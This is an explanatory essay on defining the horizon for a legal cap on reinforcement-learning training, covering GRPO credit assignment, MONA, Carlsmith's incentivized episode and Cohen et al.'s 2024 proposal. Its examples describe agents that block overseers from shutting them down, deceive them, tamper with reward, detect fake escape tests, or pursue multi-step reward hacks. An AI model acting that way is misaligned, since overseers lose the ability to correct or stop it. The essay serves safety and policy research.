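# How to define the training horizon that a limit on reinforcement learning would cap

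## Reinforcement learning, episodes and the case for a horizon cap

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that the kind of behaviour that preceded high scores becomes more common. AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, learned this way, and AI companies now use the method to make language models better at hard problems and long tasks. Some researchers who worry about losing control of such systems want to limit how long after an action the score can still depend on it. A horizon cap does this by forbidding reinforcement learning beyond a stated horizon. The horizon can be measured in different units, and choosing the unit is most of the difficulty in defining a cap.

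### The vocabulary, on a lemonade stand

For example, a program might run a lemonade stand for five days. Each morning it chooses whether to spend the day selling lemonade or putting up posters. Selling brings in 10 coins that day. Putting up posters brings in nothing that day, but adds 4 coins to the income from every later day of selling.

The coins are the reward. The program's policy is the rule by which it picks an action given what it has seen so far, usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. An episode is the stretch of behaviour, from a start to an end, that the developer treats as one attempt and rewards as one, which here means the five days. A rollout, or trajectory, is the record of one such attempt. The return is the total reward over the episode:

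G = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅

Training runs the program through many episodes and shifts the policy toward choices that gave larger returns. In a five-day episode, selling every day returns 50 coins, while putting up posters on the first day and selling on the other four returns 4 × 14 = 56. Training on five-day episodes will therefore tend to produce a program that starts by putting up posters.

If the developer now cuts the episode to three days, selling throughout returns 30 and putting up posters first returns only 28. (At four days, posters first returns more, 42 to 40.) The stand works as before, and the program might even be able to predict that posters earn more in the end, but training never credits the posters of day one with the coins of day four. Mechanically, all a horizon cap does is remove the credit for results that arrive after the cut-off.

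### The same procedure with a language model

A language model produces text in tokens, which are chunks of roughly a word or less. Developers first train it to predict the next token in text that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the developer gives the model a task, such as fixing a bug in a piece of software. The model writes a reasoning trace, which is text for its own use before it answers or acts. It may also call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, read the output and write more. When it submits a result, a grader scores it, often with a 1 if the repaired software passes a set of tests and a 0 if it fails. This score is called an outcome reward because it depends on the result of the attempt, not on the individual steps.

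In one common method the model makes several attempts at the same task. Call the average score b and the score of one particular attempt R. The algorithm then moves the model's parameters in the direction

(R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the t-th token the model wrote, sₜ is everything that stood before it, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that would make that token more likely next time. If four attempts out of eight pass, b is 0.5. Every token in a passing attempt then gets a push of +0.5 and every token in a failing one a push of −0.5, including tokens that had nothing to do with the result. The opening line of the reasoning trace shares in the credit for a test that runs at the very end, however much text, however many tool calls and however many hours lie in between.

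### The argument for a cap

1. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high return.
2. When the return depends on results that arrive late, that includes behaviour which costs something now and secures the results later. The posters are a harmless case.
3. The people who oversee the system can affect those later results. They can correct it, switch it off or withhold the reward.
4. For a system capable enough to work this out, a plan that keeps the overseers from interfering can therefore bring a higher return than a plan that leaves them free to. Deceiving them may be the cheapest such plan.
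5. With a short enough horizon, most plans of this sort no longer pay.

The lemonade stand also illustrates steps 3 to 5. Ignoring the posters, suppose the owner plans to close the stand at the end of day two, and the program can spend a day making sure that she can't. Selling until she closes the stand earns 20 coins, while spending day one blocking her and then selling for four days earns 40. In two-day episodes, blocking her earns 10 coins instead of 20, so training would discourage it.

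The whole proposal depends on step 5, and it isn't obvious that a system trained on short episodes will act as if nothing after them mattered. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman defended something close to this claim in a 2022 online essay. They imagined a model that is rewarded in training whenever its code passes the tests for a task, and that later, in use, also writes the tests for its own future work. They saw no reason to fear that it would plant a faulty test, accepting a low score now to get easy scores later, because training had maximized the reward for each task separately and never the sum over tasks. They cited GPT-3 as an existing example. It doesn't write "blah" endlessly, even though that would be one way to make its text as predictable as possible overall, since the first few repetitions would be very improbable but all the later ones nearly certain.

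The GPT-3 case is weaker support than it looks, because that model learned to predict human-written text and never trained on its own output, so it had no chance to discover the trick. Barak and Edelman also conceded in a footnote that training in a series of short episodes might produce long-term goals by accident, though they expected avoiding this to be easier than giving an AI the right long-term goals. The developer's episode may also differ from what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode, the stretch of time over which training directly pressures a model to care about consequences.

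### The 2024 proposal in *Science*

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell turned the argument into a policy proposal in *Science* in April 2024. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* starts from reinforcement learning agents that plan over a long time horizon far more effectively than people do. If such a system's objective is to maximize its reward, and someone at some point withholds the reward, it has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop if it gets the chance. They extend the point to a wider class, which they call long-term planning agents. The host of a Center for AI Policy podcast read the definition to Cohen that September. It describes such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon".

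Their core proposal is that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs". They add that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

Cohen argued in the interview that governments could not safely test such systems instead of prohibiting them, because a valid test would have to give the agent a real chance to escape control, and it might succeed. A fake chance works only if the agent doesn't notice that it is fake, since an agent that notices has every reason to behave well until deployment. He said that even hundreds of papers showing that such tests work on the most advanced agents of the day would have no bearing on the first agents able to tell that the chance is fake.

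The argument applies to a particular kind of agent, which Cohen described in an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. They assumed an agent that forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and acts rationally under uncertainty, which includes gathering information when the benefit justifies it. The agent can't rule out in advance that tampering with the channel that delivers its reward would bring high reward, and it can experiment with that channel with little downside. At least one course of action open to it would lead to a successful takeover. They took no position on whether people are likely to build such an agent. Cohen considered the chatbots of 2024 reinforcement learners only in a technical sense, and weak ones, because most of their strength came from imitating human text.

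Cohen also described a design that illustrates a strict limit on the horizon, called "boxed myopic AI". The agent works with a person in a sealed room. When the person wants to leave, they press a button that ends the episode, and the door opens only after it has ended. The agent may understand how its words will affect the world outside, but those effects come after the episode, when they can no longer change its reward. However, such an agent can't deal with the economy at high frequency, which is a large part of what companies want agents for.

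The article doesn't specify how long a horizon must be to count as long, which matters a great deal to anyone drafting a cap. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, found that the amount of computation used in training was the only specific criterion the article offered for deciding which of these agents are too dangerous to build. When the podcast host asked Cohen for the best boundary available, he named a list of dangerous capabilities and an estimate of the resources and training regime needed to reach them, but no length of time. He did call long-horizon reinforcement learning agents the central example of the class in current research. A horizon cap would regulate the training method, which a developer can write down and an auditor can check, instead of a disposition to plan that nobody yet knows how to measure. But a cap needs a specific horizon length, which the 2024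 proposal could do without.

### Two kinds of doubt

Some critics think the danger is overstated, and others think the gains from long-horizon training are too large to give up. These objections lead to quite different conclusions about a cap.

Barak and Edelman belong with the first group. They accepted for the sake of argument that an AI with long-term goals could exist, but denied that it would have much of an advantage over people who use AIs with short-term goals. Their main reason was that the real world is close to chaotic. A sophisticated weather model beats a simple one over days and then gradually loses its lead, and they expected the same pattern in strategy. They also cited scores from Swedish army entrance examinations, in which male chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 on a cognitive score and male medical doctors averaged 7.4, although the executives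 earned about three times as much. This is weak evidence about machines, because the executives and doctors differ by well under one standard deviation and the question is what happens far outside the human range.

They also had a technical reason. Suppose each step of a task has a probability p of leading to a dead end, and the reward comes only after H steps. The chance of reaching the reward is then (1 − p)^H. With p at 1 per cent, a 100-step attempt succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, and a 1,000-step attempt about once in 23,000. The model would have almost no rewards to learn from. The formula is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on p. A model that has already learned a great deal from human text makes fewer fatal mistakes, and with p at 0.01 per cent, the 1,000-step attempt succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. In 2022 Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning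 had had very limited success outside games and simple settings, but OpenAI's o1 and its successors have since made that judgement out of date.

Although the essay argues against alarm, it ends by calling for more work on equally powerful systems restricted to short horizons. This is consistent, because forbidding long horizons would sacrifice little if they add little.

A commenter under Barak and Edelman's essay doubted that. Suppose a company wants a model to write good code. It can have people read the code, ask the model to explain its choices and judge the work without running it. Or it can run the code, monitor resource use and see what users say in the first hour after deployment. The first way may handicap the model, though the commenter thought it unclear by how much. The second gives the model an incentive to make the first hour look good. If the company later discovers this and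 trains against it, the reward depends on what people found out later, and the horizon has grown. Another commenter replied that such tampering would hurt the company's own profits, so companies would take care to prevent it. They might, but the obvious way to prevent it is to check results later and train on what the check finds, so a series of sensible fixes can lengthen the horizon without anyone having decided to do so. I think this is a better reason for a written limit than any claim about how well AIs would perform as chief executives.

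Developers could still use reinforcement learning under a cap. They could use an approval reward, which scores a step by how useful an overseer expects it to be, not by its observed results. It is unclear whether models trained this way would keep pace with models trained on outcomes. Even if long-horizon training were worth no more than a moderate increase in computing power, most developers would probably choose it unless a rule stopped them. Countries would have the same incentive, since one that ignored the cap might pull ahead of those that kept it. A cap would then need coordination roughly similar to what has kept the number of nuclear states small.

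*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay written around the time of OpenAI's o3, argues that reinforcement learning on human ratings mostly teaches a model to apply its existing knowledge helpfully. Open-ended reinforcement learning on hard problems, it argues, rewards planning ahead and so makes strategic deception much more likely. One commenter replied that the worry doesn't fully apply, because these models are rewarded for answering questions correctly rather than for accomplishing things in the world. The commenter also thought legislation very unlikely, because the case against the training wasn't strong enough to convince the public. The essay's author largely agreed about the danger, ranking training on real-world tasks as far more dangerous than training on mathematics, and mathematics as more dangerous than plain language modelling. If that ranking is right, a cap based only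 on the length of an attempt will treat a long proof and a long business negotiation alike, although only the negotiation gives the model practice at managing people.

### What existing rules count

The rules and recommendations that Osogami reviewed in 2025 mostly set their thresholds by training compute, as the EU AI Act does, and he reports none that specifies a training horizon. His review predates the laws, treaty drafts and company commitments of 2026, so the drafters of a cap should check those before claiming that theirs is the first horizon cap.

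The closest proposals limit what an agent may do after training. Osogami would limit the number of actions an agent takes in a row without a human. He argues that if experience shows that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, then sequences of T actions carry low risk, and agents may take T. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes ceilings on agency, along with mandated tests, limits for particular domains and insurance priced by how agentic a system is. Neither kind of limit would cap the training horizon. A company could train a model on the results of month-long projects and then let it act only ten steps at a time, which would satisfy a limit on action sequences without changing the incentive created by training.

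A cap on training needs its own unit, and there are four candidates. The simplest is the number of tokens, or units of text, that the model produces in an episode. The second is the number of environment steps, where each step is an action followed by either a reward or an outside response that the model can react to. The third is clock time, the length of the episode in minutes, hours or days. The fourth is consequence reach, the time from an action to its last effect that can still change the reward for that action.

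## What a cap has to track

Tokens, environment steps, clock time and consequence reach can give very different measurements of the same training run, so whoever drafts a cap has to decide what the measure should track. The argument for a cap is about an incentive, so a suitable measure would grow when more distant results start to count towards the reward and shrink when they stop. Developers often use the word "episode" for something other than the period over which results count towards the reward, although the word seems to fit.

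### Two meanings of "episode"

In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the unit that a developer chooses to call an episode, such as one game for a chess program or one conversation for a chatbot. The incentivized episode is the period over which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences. A consequence falls inside this period if it actually happens and then influences the gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the model's parameters.

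If training starts on 1 January and ends on 1 July, no adjustment can depend on anything that happens after 1 July, so the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months. It may be much shorter. If training only counts the gold coins that a model collects within ten minutes of acting, nothing that happens later can affect the gradients, and training doesn't penalize the model for ignoring it.

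The model may still end up with the goal of getting as many gold coins as possible over all time. With that goal, it could do just as well in the first ten minutes as it would with the shorter-term one. It could also do slightly worse and keep the goal anyway, because training doesn't remove every imperfection. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so can't have selected anyone for the effects of their actions in a trillion years, yet some people care about what the world will be like then. Training can therefore produce goals that extend beyond the incentivized episode, which describes only the pressure on the model.

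The two kinds of episode often coincide, because the developer gives the reward at the end of the unit, resets the environment, and leaves the model no obvious way to influence the next attempt. But somebody has to check that this holds for each set-up. If a program's actions on Monday change its rewards on Tuesday, calling each day an episode doesn't settle whether training pushes the program to sacrifice Monday's reward for Tuesday's, and the answer can depend on the training algorithm. Carlsmith worried that readers would confuse the two meanings and take unjustified comfort from a short episode. A rule that limited "episode length" without defining it would write this confusion into law and let the developer choose what gets measured.

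### Putting the horizon into the objective

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) formalize an idea closely related to Carlsmith's verbal definition. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a training method meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where a model gets a high reward by following an undesired plan whose steps work only together.

Number the steps of an episode from 1 to T. At step i the program finds itself in state sᵢ, takes action aᵢ and receives the reward r(sᵢ, aᵢ). Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that chooses aᵢ to maximize

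r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ], summed from j = i + 1 to j = T

The first term is the immediate reward. The sum adds up all the later ones, and E means the average over chance events and over what the policy will do at those later steps. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. On the lemonade stand, with five days and γ = 1, putting up posters on day one scores 0 + 56 and selling scores 10 + 40, if the program sells on all the other days. (Coins count the same whenever they arrive.)

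The one-step, or myopic, objective removes the sum:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ)

This is the same as setting γ to 0. Posters now score 0 and selling scores 10, so training never favours posters. A program trained this way would also be bad at anything that requires preparation. MONA makes up for this with a second kind of reward:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward as before, and rᴬ is an approval reward for the action's expected help with the rest of the task. If the stand's owner reckons that posters on day one will bring in 16 extra coins later, they score 16 against 10 for selling, and the program puts them up. Spending the day on preventing her from closing the stand earns no coins that day and presumably no approval, so it scores 0. The foresight comes from her forecast instead of from the later coins. (If she waited to see the coins before giving her approval, the original incentive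 would return.)

Farquhar and colleagues also describe a range of objectives between these extremes, which they call M-step myopia. The program chooses aᵢ to maximize

E[ Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ rᴵ(sⱼ, aⱼ) ] + rᴬ(sₖ, aₖ), summed from j = i to j = i + M, with k = i + M + 1

The program gets credit for rewards over the next M steps, and the overseer's approval stands in for everything after that. A discount factor reduces distant rewards gradually, whereas M excludes all rewards after a fixed number of steps. In the stand example, with γ = 1 and no approval, training favours selling when M = 2, which covers three days, and posters when M = 3, which covers four.

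As printed, the formula sums M + 1 rewards, the present one and M later ones, although the paper elsewhere gives MONA a horizon of 1. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, counts from 0 to h − 1, so a horizon of h covers h rewards. A legal limit of "one step" could therefore cover one reward or two, which means one week or two on a project where a step takes a week.

The window also moves with the action. With M = 2, the choice on day one depends on rewards up to day three, but the choice on day two depends on rewards up to day four. The program's day-two earnings depend on what it has learned to do that day, so the coins of day four can indirectly affect the training of the day-one choice. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this coupling for M greater than 1 and call its effects hard to predict, though probably more benign than optimizing for the distant rewards directly.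 A cap of M steps therefore removes direct credit for later rewards, but not all of their influence on training.

### Which later events the program has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the difference between ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. It uses a definition from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. Take some variable X that an agent might influence, such as whether the owner is able to close the stand. Imagine that the agent could choose its effect on X separately from all the other effects of its action. If that choice would change the reward it can expect, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, there is such an incentive if, for every optimal policy,

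E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where U is the total reward and X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had taken some other action d. On the left-hand side X alone responds to d, and the rest of the world responds to the action the policy really takes.

We can rule out an incentive without calculating these averages. Everitt and colleagues draw a diagram with nodes for the decision, each variable and the rewards that the agent maximizes, and arrows from causes to effects. They prove that an incentive to control X is possible exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a reward node. In their example, a recommender system picks posts for a user and the developer rewards clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, which change the clicks, so the system has a potential incentive to manipulate opinions. If the developer instead rewards the clicks that a separate model predicts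 from the user's original preferences, the posts may still change opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward.

Theorem 3.1 of *MONA* applies this to an action aᵢ. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on all the states sᵢ, …, s_T and all the rewards rᵢ, …, r_T. A MONA agent has one on sᵢ, on the immediate reward and on the approval for that action, but on none of the later states or rewards. (In the diagram, sᵢ is the state that aᵢ leads to.) The proof follows the arrows. Under ordinary training there is a path

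aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

for every later step j, and rⱼ is among the rewards that the agent maximizes. Under MONA the same chain of events still happens in the world, but none of the later rewards belongs to the objective for aᵢ. A path through sᵢ₊₁ therefore leads to nothing that counts. On the lemonade stand, locking the owner out on day one still produces coins on days three to five, and the day-one choice gets no credit for them.

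If the diagram has no path, there can be no incentive, whatever the numbers are. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, and whether there is one depends on the details. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the diagram also can't compare the strengths of different incentives, so a reward worth a thousandth of a coin gets the same arrow as one worth a million coins.

MONA also leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action, because her approval is part of the objective. And the theorem concerns what an optimal policy would gain from control, not what a trained model is trying to do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses "intention" only for the reasons an agent chose its policy. A model could have learned to protect itself in another part of its training, and could keep that habit under a one-step objective that does nothing to encourage it.

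### Is the incentivized episode a confused idea?

Carlsmith had claimed that, by definition, training doesn't directly pressure a model to care about anything after the incentivized episode. A commenter under the Alignment Forum version of his text replied that early rewards can favour late goals. For any date, a developer could reward signs that the model cares about what happens after that date. With good enough tools for reading a network's internal workings, the developer could even reward the internal patterns that make up such caring. This training would push the model toward a long-term goal even though every reward arrived early.

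The commenter admitted that the example is contrived, but the same thing could happen by accident whenever a long-term goal tends to go along with high short-term reward. The commenter thought directness makes no difference here, since keeping x small also keeps x² small, whichever of the two is being adjusted. The commenter suggested the term "incentivizing episode", because the definition identifies which events do the incentivizing but not what they incentivize.

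Carlsmith concedes a good part of this. He allows that a model trying to "maximize gold coins over all time" might collect more coins within the ten minutes than a model with the ten-minute goal, perhaps because the all-time goal is simpler and leaves more capacity for finding coins. He also describes a company that rewards actions when they look good for long-term profit. If the company's judgement is good enough, the model with the highest reward may be one that pursues long-term profit. He grants that in such cases it is more natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards the longer goal.

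He still counts these goals as "beyond-episode" because they extend past the consequences that causally affect the gradients. He doesn't count sensitivity that comes from an overseer's predictions, even though a perfect predictor could produce the same gradients as the events themselves. He admits that a precise definition might get tricky and doesn't attempt one.

If the aim is to forecast which goals a model will form, the commenter seems to be right, since no definition can guarantee that short-term rewards produce short-term goals. The objection is much weaker against using the concept in a cap, because a cap limits a cause, and "incentivizing episode" is a good name for that cause. The training set-up determines which consequences can change an update, even if the model's goals turn out to reach further. A cap's defenders do have to give up the claim that training under it guarantees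 a model without long-term goals, and experiments are needed to find out how often such goals appear anyway.

There are still reasons to expect a shorter incentivized episode to help. Carlsmith points out that if a model is trained on month-long episodes and seeks reward within the episode, it has an incentive to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process that will yield reward within the month. He also tentatively thinks such a model is somewhat more likely than one trained on shorter episodes to acquire goals that extend past its episode, since it will have had more practice reasoning about distant consequences and will predict them better. And he has a hazy intuition, which he says he can't justify, that a model trained to care about a month is more likely than one trained to care about five minutes to go on to care about the indefinite future.

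### Four tests for a measure

The discussion so far suggests four questions to ask about any unit for a cap:

1. Does the measure rise and fall with the incentive?
2. Can someone compute it from the training set-up?
3. Can a developer lower it on paper without changing the incentive?
4. Does it spare harmless training?

The first question is about the direct incentive, which is the credit an action receives for later results. The model's performance is a poor substitute for measuring this. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step problem where an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and scores 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the other path and scores −91. An agent with a short horizon can also stumble on the first half of a long reward hack if that half brings a high reward by itself. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than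 a search for the whole plan, but it means that an inspector can't infer the length of the horizon from high scores or the absence of hacks. A good measure would also give some weight to the size of the late rewards, which the diagrams can't represent.

An auditor can check a cap only if its measure can be computed from the set-up. Everitt and colleagues note that their method requires knowing what causes what, but that this often follows from how the designers built the agent and its objective, which is encouraging for a cap. Carlsmith thinks that examining the training process closely should in theory reveal many or all of the incentives, but he considers the incentivized episode hard to measure and wants experiments as well. The auditor also needs to know more than the reward rule, because the training algorithm and anything that carries over between attempts can lengthen the horizon.

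A developer who wants to get under a cap can exploit any leeway in how its units are defined. On the lemonade stand, the program could submit a plan for all five days on the first morning and receive the total at the end. Training would then count as one step instead of five but still maximize the five-day total, so a plan that begins with locking the owner out would earn the same reward as under ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep a step safely smaller than one in which the agent could do something unacceptably dangerous, and they admit that nobody knows how small this is for a strongly superhuman system. Their advice assumes a designer who wants the protection, but a company under competitive pressure would want to avoid it, so the rule itself would have to define what counts as a step.

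It is important that a cap spare harmless training, because long horizons are often useful. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, listed the planning horizon among the settings that raise or limit an agent's performance. They saw an advantage of reinforcement learning in letting a user judge the outcome while the agent works out which earlier actions deserve the credit, such as which moves won a game of Go. A short horizon gives up some of this advantage. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition. They also doubt that it could produce a move like Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and top players at first took for a blunder, because no human overseer would have approved of such a move in advance. They don't recommend MONA for present systems.

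Go also shows that the first and last tests can conflict. Training a Go program credits early moves with a win a hundred moves later, so a measure that accurately tracks the incentive will be high. But the rules define winning completely, and no move on the board can deceive or disable the people in charge. A cap could exempt closed games like Go, or use a measure that counts only effects outside the game.

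The length of the whole training run, which Carlsmith uses as an upper bound, would be a simple measure, but it passes only one of the tests. Anyone with the start and end dates can compute it. However, six months of ten-minute coin-collecting tasks measures the same as six months of month-long business projects, so a limit that stops the projects also stops the coin collecting. The developer could also get a lower measurement by dividing the run into three two-month runs, each starting from the model the last one produced, without changing any rewards.

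## Counting tokens, and why a 100,000-token reasoning trace is hard to classify

Developers normally set a maximum length for the text a model writes during reinforcement learning, such as 32,768 tokens, because the model has to stop at some point and the hardware can hold only so much text. A token cap would forbid settings above some ceiling. An auditor could read the setting and compare it with the recorded rollouts, which probably makes this the easiest kind of cap to enforce.

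### Which tokens count

If a cap allows 50,000 tokens per episode, the count depends on whether it includes text the model didn't write. When a model uses tools, part of the text in its rollout comes from files, web pages and error messages. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains an agent to manage its notes while it works through long material, counts tokens in two ways. Its response budget includes what the tools return, but its training update averages over only the tokens the model generated.

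The two counts can differ widely. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) trains models to find and condense the evidence in long documents. In the last stage of training, a rollout of the smaller model can run to 133,120 tokens, of which the model writes at most 2,048. A cap that counted all the text would class this as a very long episode, although the model only reads a long document and writes a few pages about it.

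Counting only the model's own tokens seems better, since training makes those more or less likely, but it leaves out whatever happens between them. For example, a model could write a thirty-token command that launches an advertising campaign, receive one line of sales figures a month later, and be rewarded based on those figures. The month would add almost nothing to the token count, whether or not the count included the sales figures.

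Parallel attempts are easier to deal with. A cap should apply to each attempt separately, because no attempt can change the score of another. If a model makes eight attempts at the same problem, at 100,000 tokens each, the total of 800,000 tokens measures the size of the computation, not the distance between an action and its reward.

A model can hand parts of its work to sub-agents, which are copies of itself. Suppose the main model writes 10,000 tokens and starts ten sub-agents that write 40,000 tokens each, for a total of 410,000. If the sub-agents all work at the same time, the longest chain of text in which each piece builds on the last is at most about 50,000 tokens. If each sub-agent continues from the previous one's result, the chain is 410,000 tokens long. The longest chain is a better count than the total because it follows the path from the first action to the reward. If a rule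 counted each agent's text separately, a developer could present the sequential version as eleven short episodes.

The last choice is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers build their own tokenizers, with different vocabularies. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a recent family of open models, mentions a vocabulary of more than 100,000 entries, and TestingCatalog gives 160,000 for another open model, Kimi K2 Thinking. A larger vocabulary contains more long chunks, so it usually needs fewer tokens for the same text. If one tokenizer averages four characters per token and another averages five, a trace of 400,000 characters is 100,000 tokens long with the first and 80,000 with the second. A rule could avoid most of this problem by naming a reference tokenizer or by counting characters, although the second option would favour languages such as Chinese,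 which need fewer characters for the same text.

### How one reward reaches every token

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a common version of the method that compares each attempt's score with the average for the task. It also takes the spread of the scores into account. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and two are correct. A correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so

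mean = 2/8 = 0.25

standard deviation = √[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8] = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433

GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage:

correct: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

wrong: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) writes the standard deviation this way. Code that divides by 7 instead of 8 under the root gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight, so if only one of the eight attempts were correct, its advantage would be +2.65. If all eight were correct or all were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

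Now suppose that one of the correct attempts is 100,000 tokens long. Leaving aside the details that limit the size of an update, training pushes the model's parameters in the direction

1.73 · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), for every t from 1 to 100,000

The number in front of each token's gradient is the same for the first token as for the last. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that this must be so whenever the only reward comes at the end and isn't discounted. The parameters still don't move equally for every token, because a token that the model was already almost certain to write has a gradient close to zero. Many versions of GRPO also divide by the length of the attempt, which shrinks the update from every token in a long attempt by the same factor. *PBSD* (2026), which trains search agents, points out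 that the credit also stays the same from one tool call to the next.

Even such a crude signal can teach the model something. Suppose half of the attempts at a problem open with a proof by induction, and 30 per cent of these succeed. The other half open with a proof by contradiction, and 20 per cent succeed. The overall success rate is still 25 per cent, so the induction openings get an average advantage of about 0.05/0.433 ≈ +0.12 and the contradiction openings about −0.12. Any single opening gets +1.73 or −0.58, depending mostly on what the model writes afterwards. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats the effect of this later text as noise, which can be much larger than the token's own contribution. Over several hundred attempts, though, the noise averages out, and the model learns to start with induction.

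This calculation doesn't depend on the number of tokens between the opening and the answer. If the success rates are 30 and 20 per cent, the average push on the opening is the same whether the answer comes 300 or 100,000 tokens later. A longer trace gives the model more chances to go wrong, which may bring the two success rates closer together, but the distance itself doesn't weaken the push. A token count therefore shows how far back the credit goes, but is a poor measure of how strong the incentive is.

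Researchers are working on ways to assign credit to smaller parts of a trace. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) surveys methods that score segments or sub-problems separately, and *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) names token-level credit inside a reasoning trace as a main aim for future work. These methods could make the training update for an early token reflect what that token contributed. But if that contribution is still to the final answer, the token gets a cleaner signal about a distant result, and the horizon stays the same.

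### One action or 100,000 decisions

A 100,000-token reasoning trace can reasonably count as short. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the model receives a reward or an outside response that it could react to. A model working through a maths problem receives neither until it answers, so its whole trace is a single action. By this count, training on 100,000-token traces has a horizon of one step, the same as training on one-word answers.

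The trace can equally well count as 100,000 decisions. Mishra and colleagues describe text generation this way, with each token as an action. An early choice, such as which intermediate result to prove, may take thousands of tokens to carry out and earn reward only if the final answer is right. Formally, this has the same structure as the lemonade stand, with 100,000 days instead of five. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) also holds that a single-turn task can be long-horizon if it consists of many difficult problems that depend on one another.

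Both readings appear in published training formulas. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an early open reasoning model, treats the output as one unit and compares its probability under the new and the old policy. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on another open reasoning model, compares the probabilities token by token. But the probability of a whole output o, given a question q, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

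π(o | q) = π(o₁ | q) · π(o₂ | q, o₁) · π(o₃ | q, o₁, o₂) · …

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so

∇ log π(o | q) = Σₜ ∇ log π(oₜ | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

Making one long action more likely is therefore the same as giving an equal push to each of its tokens. The two formulas differ in how they weight tokens and limit large updates, but both apply the same final reward to the same tokens. We can't use the mathematics of the update to classify the trace as long or short.

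A cap should depend on what happens between the early token and the reward. In a diagram like those Everitt and colleagues draw, the arrows for a maths problem run from the first token to the rest of the trace, then to the answer, and then to the mark. Until the model answers, they pass only through its own text. Locking the owner out of the lemonade stand was useful because she could close it. If nobody outside the model does anything between token 1 and token 100,000, there is no one to lock out, however far ahead the model plans. So I think the single-action reading is the right one for a cap, as long as nothing outside the model responds during the trace.

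That condition is easy to break. Suppose the model runs a piece of code at token 50,000 and reads the result. The trace now has two steps, although its length is the same and GRPO handles it the same way. If the model instead sends an email at token 50,000 and reads the reply, it can influence a person whose later behaviour affects its reward. Current models mix thinking and acting freely. *DeepSeek-V4* describes conversations with tools in which the model keeps all of its earlier reasoning, across tool calls and new user messages, so that it can maintain one line of thought over a long task. The transcript of such a task may look like a single very long trace, and someone has to search it for the points where the model acted and got a response.

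### What training rewards inside the trace

DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output had the right format. The developers deliberately placed no constraints on the reasoning in between. During training the traces grew longer, and the model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The model began to check its work and try alternative approaches. In one example, it writes "Wait, wait" partway through some algebra and goes back over the problem from the start. The reward did not include anything for backtracking, but presumably attempts that backtracked ended in a correct answer more often.

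*MiniMax-M1* reports that individual words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", which often mark a fork in the reasoning, were important enough to justify changing the training algorithm. The starting model rarely wrote these words, and because the standard algorithm limits large changes in probability, it dropped them from later updates. The new algorithm keeps every token in the update, so a "Wait" thousands of tokens before the answer could continue to receive credit for the answer.

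Training also teaches a model to manage its effort. An attempt that reaches the length limit before giving an answer normally gets no reward, so the model does better if it abandons a hopeless approach in time. When the MiniMax developers raised the limit, wrong attempts grew longer much faster than correct ones and often reached the limit first. Some of this length was repetition. The developers had to stop any attempt in which 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model was stuck in a loop. A token count includes these loops as well as the reasoning.

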